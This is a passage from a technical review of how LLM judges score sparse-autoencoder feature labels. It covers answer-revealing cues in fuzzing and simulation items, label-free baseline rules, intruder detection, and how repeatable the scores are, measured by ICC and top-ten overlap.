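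The result also matters for comparisons between autoencoders. Features that fire on a single word are easy to label, so an autoencoder with many of them can get a higher average score than one with more abstract features. Poor reconstruction also doesn't reliably lower the average. On the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, a very small autoencoder reconstructed the model's activity clearly worse than the standard one, but its labels scored about the same.

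Some of the published labels are puzzling. One feature of the fully randomised model is labelled "Polite expressions of gratitude, commonly used in informal written communication", but its examples show it firing on "cou", in words such as "couple". The label still scores 0.946. The feature may also fire on words of thanks elsewhere, since features of random networks often respond to a few unrelated tokens. The judge may also have been able to tell the test items apart without relying on the label.

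### Answering from the marks

Chen examined how much the construction of the test items reveals the correct answers, using the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random GPT-2 features. A typical run has 20 activating and 5 non-activating windows, each 17 tokens long. The activating windows are cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle (ninth) token in 91.3 per cent of them.

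In an activating window, the software then marks every token with at least 30 per cent of the window's highest activation, which almost always includes the centre token. In a non-activating window, it marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions. But it resets the random number generator for each window, so the marked positions are the same in every non-activating window of a run and almost never include the centre.

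Non-activating windows also have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in activating windows. This is because the software sets the number for non-activating windows to the average number of active tokens in the activating ones, rounded up, and that average includes weakly active tokens that it doesn't mark.

A program can use either difference without reading a word of the text:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
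|---|---|
| Answer "yes" if the centre token is marked | 0.979 |
| Answer "yes" unless the number of marks is the one used for non-activating windows | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the label | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, using the label | 0.812 |

The stored judges average 0.838 over all runs. The centre rule beat Gemini on 312 of its 500 runs and lost on 59. It beat Llama on 437 runs and lost on 23.

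However, Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in non-activating windows were instead at positions drawn separately for each window, they would fall on the centre about a fifth of the time, and the centre rule would score 0.880. It would then beat the judges on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily happen by chance. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable.

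Longer windows remove the position cue but not the difference in the number of marks. Chen found 27 newer runs, for 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, that used 127-token windows with the peak anywhere in the window. In these runs, the centre rule scored 0.552, the counting rule 0.981 and the judges 0.794. Non-activating windows had about 20 marks and activating ones about 9.

### Cues in delphi and in simulation data

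Current versions of delphi have a different cue. By default, delphi no longer centres its 32-token windows on the peak, but it always marks position 24 in non-activating windows, counting from 0. Only 4.3 per cent of activating windows have a mark there. A rule that answers "yes" when position 24 is unmarked therefore scores

$$\frac{0.957+1}{2}\approx0.978$$

Centring the windows makes this rule useless, because activating windows then have a mark at position 24 too. The non-activating windows still have an extra mark at position 31, and a rule that checks for this mark scores 0.994. Chen chose position 31 after seeing the data, which slightly favours the rule.

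Chen also found that delphi draws the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same random seed, so the explainer had seen 10 of the 50 activating test examples for every feature. This overlap doesn't help a label-free rule, but it could raise the scores of labels that describe those 10 examples well.

Detection items have no marks, so rules of this kind don't work on them, even when the windows are centred on the peak, as in SAEBench. Jev, the commercial judge model that Chen used, scored 0.803 on detection with the right labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones in a direct check on 50 GPT-2 features.

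In simulation, centring the windows is a cue even without marks. A rule can predict an activation of 1 on the centre token and 0 elsewhere. If only centre tokens are ever active, the correlation with the true activations is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens at a centre and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. Take 25 windows of 17 tokens, 20 with an activation of 1 at the centre and 5 with none. Then $\pi=1/17$ and $\kappa=0.5$, so the rule scores 0.89 without any idea of what the feature responds to.

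On Neuronpedia's windows, where other tokens are often active too, the rule averages 0.73. Chen ran simulation on the windows of 50 of these features, and both judges scored lower than the rule. On the 49 features used in later comparisons, Jev scored 0.478 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386.

The order of the texts is another cue in OpenAI's original simulation data, because each neuron's five texts with the highest activations come first. On 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it couldn't have used this cue, but its simulation scores were low enough that a rule that treats every token in a text alike did better.

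Chen removed the position cue by cutting new 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random place in each activating window. The best fixed position then scored only 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and Llama 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both judges therefore get useful information from the labels.

This repair can fail if the activations are recomputed without the special token that normally begins a text. Chen first left the token out, and the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's. Without the token, the model's activity at the first real word is abnormally large, and most of the feature's measured activation occurs there. Adding the token raised the correlation to 0.98.

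### The most that marks can give away

Chen also derives a limit on the score of any rule that reads only the marks. Let $s$ be whatever the rule reads, such as the number of marks, and let $p_+(s)$ and $p_-(s)$ be the shares of positive and negative items with that value. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

$$\text{TV}=\frac12\sum_s |p_+(s)-p_-(s)|$$

It is 0 if the marks have the same distribution in both kinds of item and 1 if no value occurs in both. If the rule answers "yes" with probability $g(s)$, its balanced accuracy is

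$$\frac12\left(1+\sum_s g(s)\,\big(p_+(s)-p_-(s)\big)\right)$$

The sum is largest when the rule answers "yes" exactly where $p_+(s)$ is greater than $p_-(s)$. It then adds up all the positive differences. These total the same as the negative ones, because both distributions sum to 1, so the sum equals TV. Hence

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\frac{1+\text{TV}}{2}$$

Suppose the number of marks is distributed like this:

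| Number of marks | Positive items | Negative items | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 70% | 65% |

The differences add up to 1.40, so TV is 0.70 and no rule based on the number of marks can score above 0.85. The best rule is to answer "yes" to items with one or two marks. This accepts 80 per cent of the positives and rejects 90 per cent of the negatives, for a score of 0.85.

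The centre rule scores 0.979 on the reconstructed marks, so by the same formula their TV must average at least 0.958. The marks therefore almost completely separate the two kinds of item.

Chen proposes reducing TV to zero by giving each negative item the marks of a random positive item for the same feature, in a window of the same length. If a positive item has marks on tokens 9 and 10, a negative item might get marks on its tokens 9 and 10. Any rule that uses only the marks would then score 0.5 on average. With equal numbers of positive and negative items, copying each positive item's marks exactly once would make the score exactly 0.5. Chen has not built or tested such items.

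Copying the marks would not remove every shortcut, because the bound doesn't cover rules that also use the marked words. If a judge is shown five items at once, and three have brackets around "potato" while the other two have brackets around "the" and a comma, it could guess which three are positive without a label. Running the same items with shuffled labels would test for this, since a judge that relies on such patterns would still score above 0.5.

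### Whether judges use the cues

A rule can score high even if the judges don't follow it. The judges scored 0.84 on the reconstructed items, but would have scored about 0.98 if they had answered from the centre mark alone. Paulo and colleagues' judge scored 0.51 on fuzzing with random labels, and Heap and colleagues' judge scored close to chance on the control features. Both results suggest that these judges didn't answer from the marks alone, although their items may not have had the same cues as Neuronpedia's.

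Chen looked for items where the centre cue points to the wrong answer. In the runs for the first 50 features, each of three judges had only 16 such items. Eleven were activating windows with no mark at the centre, and the judges correctly accepted nine or ten. The other five were non-activating windows with a mark at the centre, and the judges correctly rejected them all. This is too few items to rule out a modest effect, and identifying them depended partly on the reconstructed marks.

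The evidence on whether the judges used the number of marks is less clear. All three judges tended to score higher on features where the counting rule also scored higher, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have used the number of marks, or features that fire sharply on one or two tokens may be easier for both the judges and the rule.

For anyone comparing labels, it matters more whether the cues change the order of the features. Chen tested this with Jev's simulation scores for 49 features, on Neuronpedia's centred windows and on the new windows. The average score was 0.478 on the centred windows and 0.331 on the new ones, but the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The scores on the centred windows had a lower rank correlation, 0.51, with the centre rule's scores. By the criterion Chen had fixed in advance, the test did not show that the cue reorders features.

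The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. In trials with artificial scores, the criterion detected reordering only once the position cue's weight in the mixture reached about 0.6. The test also used one judge and one autoencoder, and the two sets of windows differed in length and in their share of inactive text.

The cues are a clearer problem when researchers train a judge on such data. Chen trained a small encoder to predict activations from labels and Neuronpedia's windows, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same encoder trained without labels scored 0.438, 83 per cent of that. On the new windows, the encoder trained with labels scored 0.193.

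Chen argues that a score is evidence about a label only if the judge beats the best label-free rule on the same items and, when given a shuffled label, does no better than that rule. The first condition seems too strict. A judge that scores 0.84 with the right label and 0.5 with a shuffled one must be using the label, even if a label-free rule could score 0.98. On Neuronpedia's centred windows, for example, Jev scored below the centre rule, but shuffling the labels removed 94 per cent of Jev's simulation score. The comparison with shuffled labels is therefore more useful to publish, although a label-free rule can reveal a badly built test without calling a judge.

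### Testing a feature without a label

These controls don't show why a particular label scores badly. The explainer may have missed a clear pattern in the feature, or the feature may have no pattern to describe. Paulo and Belrose's intruder detection test helps separate these cases because it uses no label. A judge looks for the one context among five that doesn't activate the feature.

The contexts are 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. The intruder comes from text that activates other features, and random tokens in it are marked. It has as many marks as the activating contexts have on average, rounded down, so that the number of marks isn't obviously different. The score is the share of intruders the judge finds, averaged over the activation deciles.

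Paulo and Belrose first did the task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Even in this very small model, most features therefore have a pattern that people can recognise from four examples.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, though it usually scored them lower. The test needs a capable judge. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27 per cent of the intruders, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

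If a feature has a detection score of 0.55 but an intruder score of 85 per cent, the judge can recognise the feature's pattern from examples. The low detection score is therefore probably due to a poor label, and it is worth asking the explainer for another. If the intruder score is instead close to 20 per cent, there may be no better label, unless the feature is easier to describe by its effect on the model's output.

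Intruder detection can also underrate features that respond to several unrelated things. Heap and colleagues list a feature from a randomised network whose label names "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog" and scores 0.915 on fuzzing. If the four examples each contained a different one of these words, the intruder would be hard to find, even though a label listing all four works well. But the "vegetables" feature would make an easy intruder test, so intruder detection can't separate learned features from those of a random network either.

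Simple rules can do well at this task too. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied it to a model that predicts protein structure. Each context showed a stretch of a protein and marked the amino acids on which the feature fired. Over 5,640 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 34.3 per cent of the intruders, while a rule that compared only the marked amino acids found 36.3 per cent. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. The results are therefore little evidence that Claude recognised anything beyond which amino acids were marked.

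The length of the judge's answer mattered even more. Jedryszek and Crook tested 20 features that were known to respond to a particular amino acid. When they limited the judge's answer to 16 tokens, it found 17 per cent of the intruders, slightly worse than guessing. With 512 tokens, it found 97 per cent. A low intruder score can therefore result from the test set-up, so it is important to include some features with a known pattern.

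Keeping the intruder test separate from the labels proved useful. Jedryszek and Crook checked the labels of the 17 features that passed against a database of protein annotations. Every label named the right amino acid. Sixteen labels also made a testable claim about the context, such as that the amino acid binds zinc, and the annotations confirmed 11 of those claims. The other five features had a recognisable pattern, but their labels claimed more about it than the data supported. To test whether a judge can recognise the context itself, Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders with the same amino acid marked, which would be equivalent to hard negatives.

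## How much the scores change when the test is repeated

Every published score depends on one sample of contexts, one version of the label and one judge. If a feature's score changes between repeats as much as it differs from other features' scores, the scores can't show which features have good labels. Part of this change is sampling error, which is easy to calculate.

### Sampling error

Let the judge be right on a share $r^+$ of activating contexts and a share $r^-$ of non-activating ones. If the test uses $n^+$ and $n^-$ contexts and the verdicts are independent, the standard error of the balanced accuracy is

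$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{r^+(1-r^+)}{n^+}+\frac{r^-(1-r^-)}{n^-}}$$

When both shares are 75 per cent, the error is about 0.03 with 100 contexts of each kind and 0.10 with ten of each. In Paulo and colleagues' main test, the middle half of features had detection scores between 0.63 and 0.85, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16. Only the error of 0.03 is small compared with that spread.

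The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) expresses this comparison as a single number, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the features' stable scores, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of a single feature's score over repeats. An ICC of 1 means every repeat gives a feature the same score. At 0, two scores of the same feature are no more alike than scores of two different features. Estimates can be slightly negative. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

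The next table shows the expected ICC if sampling error is the only source of change, the judge is right 75 per cent of the time and the features' stable scores have a standard deviation of 0.16. The figures in the last column are for 250 features with normally distributed scores.

| Contexts of each kind | Standard error | Expected ICC | Top ten features still in the top ten after a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
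| 100 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 6.8 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 2.3 |

Even with 100 contexts of each kind, a repeat would replace two or three of the ten highest-scoring features.

### Repeating the test with one thing changed

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues published the most detailed measurements of how repeatable these scores are. They studied autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each condition. Gemini Flash judged every label. They varied four parts of the procedure separately and calculated the ICC for each. Each cell below gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

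| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases) | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code) | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Sampled contexts (five random draws) | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 |

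Detection scores were repeatable when only the wording of the label changed. Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it might have found them unusually easy to recognise as equivalent. But when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICC for detection was still 0.87.

All three scores had poor reliability when the contexts changed. The results are harder to interpret when the corpus changes, because a feature may really behave differently in computer code than in an encyclopedia. However, van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text.

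A good test should give the same score whichever contexts are drawn at random. For each draw, the team took ten contexts at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, and the explainer wrote a new label from them. This row therefore combines the effects of new test contexts and a new label. One Pythia feature suggests that the change of label isn't always the cause of the variation. All five of its labels described algebraic equations and variables in nearly the same words, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

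### Why new contexts mattered so much

Van der Ben and colleagues used ten activating and ten non-activating contexts for detection. By the calculation above, sampling error from a test of that size should reduce the ICC to about 0.73, but the measured values were 0.18 and 0.07. The main reason seems to be that scores varied little between features. Their standard deviation within a draw was about 0.05, a third of the spread in Paulo and colleagues' results.

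Sampling error alone could produce all of that spread, even if every label were equally good. Suppose the judge rejects every random context and accepts, on average, two in ten activating contexts for every feature. The average score is then 0.60, close to the reported averages, with a standard error of 0.06.

The low average scores are surprising, because contexts that activate a feature strongly are usually the easiest to recognise. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it includes the confusing sentence about mislabelled tokens from Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt but omits the worked examples that make the task clearer. The autoencoders also use 160 active features per token, compared with fewer than 60 in Paulo and colleagues' work, which may make individual features harder to describe.

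The corpora were also small, with 320,000 tokens each (10,000 sequences of 32 tokens), about a thirtieth of the text that Paulo and colleagues used. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile, only 143 had ten activating contexts. The others had fewer, so each verdict on an activating context had an even larger effect on their scores.

Averaging several draws would make the scores more reliable. If the errors are independent, the average of $m$ draws has an ICC of

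$$\text{ICC}_m=\frac{m\,\text{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

Averaging ten draws would raise the ICC for detection from 0.18 to 0.68 on Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.43 on Apertus. Testing one label on ten times as many contexts would reduce the sampling error as much but wouldn't average out differences between labels.

For simulation, the paper describes the usual method, in which the judge predicts an activation for every token, but the published prompt calls for only one number per text. If the team used that prompt, each simulation score is a correlation over a handful of texts and would vary widely by chance.

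The average simulation score also varied across draws, from −0.12 to 0.52 for Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 for Apertus. Chance should change an average over this many features by only 0.02 or 0.03, and ranking the five draws by average score gives the same order for both models. Something common to all features must have changed between draws, perhaps because a shared random seed picked contexts of the same strength rank for every feature. This shift lowers the ICC for draws, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the ICC would be only about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus even without it.

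Chen's simulation scores, which used token-by-token predictions, were much more repeatable. For 49 GPT-2 features, comparing two halves of the same test set gave estimated reliabilities of 0.93 for one set of windows and 0.89 for another, even though the second had only ten windows per feature. Van der Ben and colleagues' poor result for simulation therefore doesn't apply to every version of that test.

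### Is fuzzing unreliable?

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every kind of change and shouldn't be used on its own. But their version of the test was so hard for the judge that it could hardly have been reliable. Average fuzzing scores in their experiments were between 0.51 and 0.57, little better than random labels scored in Paulo and colleagues' test. If nearly every label scores close to chance, there are few stable differences between features, so $\sigma_b$ is small and the ICC is low even if individual scores barely change.

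The choice of test items probably contributed. Paulo and colleagues sampled every activation decile, but van der Ben and colleagues used only a feature's strongest contexts. They describe their fuzzing items as coming from within activating text, which matches the design that EleutherAI's judge failed on in 2024. A judge that ignores the marks scores 0.5 under that design.

Van der Ben and colleagues also report AUC (the same measure as AUROC) instead of balanced accuracy, but the two are equal if the judge answers only 0 or 1, as their prompt requires. The coarseness of the scores is a more important limitation. All 31 fuzzing scores that the paper lists for individual features are 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60.

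Part of the criticism still holds. The rewording experiment kept the contexts the same, so sampling error can't explain the changes. Judging from the published spreads and ICCs, a new wording typically moved a detection score by about 0.045 and a fuzzing score by 0.08 or 0.09. So fuzzing was about twice as sensitive to wording in absolute terms, and it was also more sensitive relative to the spread between features. Under new draws, though, fuzzing had the highest ICC of the three scores.

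There is also indirect evidence that Paulo and colleagues' version is more reliable. If measurement errors are independent, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing and human ratings therefore implies a reliability of at least $0.69^2\approx0.48$, well above the 0.24 and 0.27 that van der Ben and colleagues found for rewording. This bound comes from a sample of only 81 labels, and nobody seems to have repeated the larger test to measure its reliability directly. The results are a reason to distrust a fuzzing score from a few items with an average near 0.5, but not to discard fuzzing altogether.

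Van der Ben and colleagues did not test embedding scores. An encoder gives the same vector each time it processes the same text, so repeating the embedding test on identical inputs should give the same score. No one has measured how much the scores depend on the contexts and the wording of the label.

### Stable averages, changing rankings

Average detection scores hardly changed between draws, staying between 0.61 and 0.63 for Pythia and between 0.599 and 0.604 for Apertus. But the set of highest-scoring features changed almost completely, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to choose features for steering or closer study.

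Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the lift, which is the Jaccard similarity, or overlap, of the two top-ten lists divided by the value expected for random lists. For lists of $k$ features out of $N$, they take the expected value to be $k/(2N-k)$. The next table converts their results back into the approximate number of features shared by two top-ten lists, for Pythia and then Apertus. Random lists would share about half a feature on average.

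| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 9.0, 9.3 | 3.0, 3.9 | 7.0, 9.3 |
| Explainer | 0.9, 2.2 | 2.8, 2.9 | 3.8, 2.2 |
| Corpus | 2.1, 4.0 | 1.4, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Sampled contexts | 0.8, 0.6 | 2.3, 2.6 | 0.3, 0.6 |

The detection result for a change of explainer looks odd, because with an ICC of 0.75, about four of the top ten features should stay in the top ten. Ties may be the cause. With ten contexts of each kind, scores move in steps of 0.05, so many features can share the same high score, and which of them make the top ten is then arbitrary. Using more contexts would reduce the number of ties.

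Choosing between labels for the same feature is harder still, because their scores usually differ less than those of different features. Chen compared 105 labels for the 49 features on two test sets. The two halves of a test set gave different best labels for a feature in 25 per cent of cases for one set and 31 per cent for the other. There were therefore enough windows to rank features consistently, but too few to choose reliably between labels. Testing competing labels on identical contexts helps, because neither is then tested on easier cases.

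### Pipeline choices and autoencoder design

Van der Ben and colleagues also tested whether these choices affect scores more than the autoencoder's design does. They compared a standard autoencoder with a Matryoshka one and a BatchTopK one, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. They then fitted a statistical model that splits the variance in scores among its sources. The percentages below are for Pythia and Apertus.

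| Source of variance | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60, 46 | 48, 29 | 38, 39 |
| Sampled contexts | 20, 17 | 11, 8 | 50, 47 |
| Explainer | 11, 9 | 11, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Wording | 8, 13 | 29, 57 | 4, 5 |
| Autoencoder design | 1, 15 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The four pipeline choices together account for at least 85 per cent in every case. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, but they lead to the same conclusion. The percentages in each column add up to about 100, which leaves nothing for stable differences between features, so they must be shares of the variance from these five sources, not of all the variance in the scores.

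This comparison also makes differences between designs look harder to detect than they are. Researchers compare designs by averaging over many features, and independent errors mostly cancel in an average. An error of 0.10 per feature becomes an error of 0.006 in the average of 250 features. A change that moves all the scores in the same direction does not cancel. On Pythia, for example, average detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora and from 0.657 to 0.678 across the three designs.

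On Apertus, the BatchTopK autoencoder had an average detection score of 0.70 and the other two scored 0.62, a difference far too large to be sampling error. But the same BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.62 in the explainer experiment and 0.70 in the rewording experiment, with labels from Gemini Flash both times. An apparently minor difference in set-up therefore changed the score as much as the autoencoder's design did. The number of activating contexts may be the cause, because the spread of scores between features was also three times as wide in the rewording experiment.

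Comparing average scores from different papers is therefore unsafe. Comparisons within one study are more reliable if the researchers use the same pipeline throughout and test enough features. For example, skip transcoders scored higher than autoencoders on detection in every model tested, and the gap was several times the sampling error.

### Changing the judge

Van der Ben and colleagues used one judge and one layer of each model, so they couldn't measure the effect of changing either. In *C²R*, feature scores from GPT-5 correlated with those from the original judge, GPT-5-mini, at between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on how the autoencoder was trained. Both judges come from the same developer, so their scores may agree more closely than those of unrelated models.

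A judge can also give different answers to the same input. In two checks, Chen sent identical inputs to Jev, the commercial judge model, twice. Fewer than 10 per cent of its token-level predictions were exactly the same, but the two sets correlated at 0.997 in one check and 0.995 in the other, so this source of error is negligible for Jev. It could be larger for a judge that writes its answers as text, since a small change in probability can turn a 0 into a 1.

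### Checking and reporting stability

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before interpreting a difference between scores:

1. Choose one factor to vary. They recommend the random draw of contexts, because it costs the least to repeat and often causes the largest changes.
2. Run the whole evaluation several times, changing only that factor.
3. Calculate the ICC. A value below 0.5 means that the scores are too unreliable to interpret without further repeats.
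4. Calculate the lift for the top-ranked features. A value below 2 means that the ranking is close to random.

Running the detection test five times on 1,000 features, with 100 contexts per feature, would cost about \$29 at 2024 prices. Keeping the labels fixed in some runs and rewriting them in others would be more informative, because it would separate errors in the test from differences between labels.

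The threshold for rankings is too low to be useful. With 250 features, a lift of 2 means that two top-ten lists share fewer than one feature on average. Anyone selecting individual features should report how many of them reappear when the test is repeated. An ICC above 0.5 doesn't prove that the test is good either, because a judge that relied on cues in the test items could give highly repeatable scores.

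Van der Ben and colleagues also list the minimum that a paper should report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating contexts and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the lift

Readers also need to know the judge and its prompt, the number and source of non-activating contexts, and, for fuzzing, where the wrong marks were, because these choices can change a score just as much as those listed above. Publishing the judge's verdict on each context would be better still, since other researchers could then calculate the sampling error themselves.
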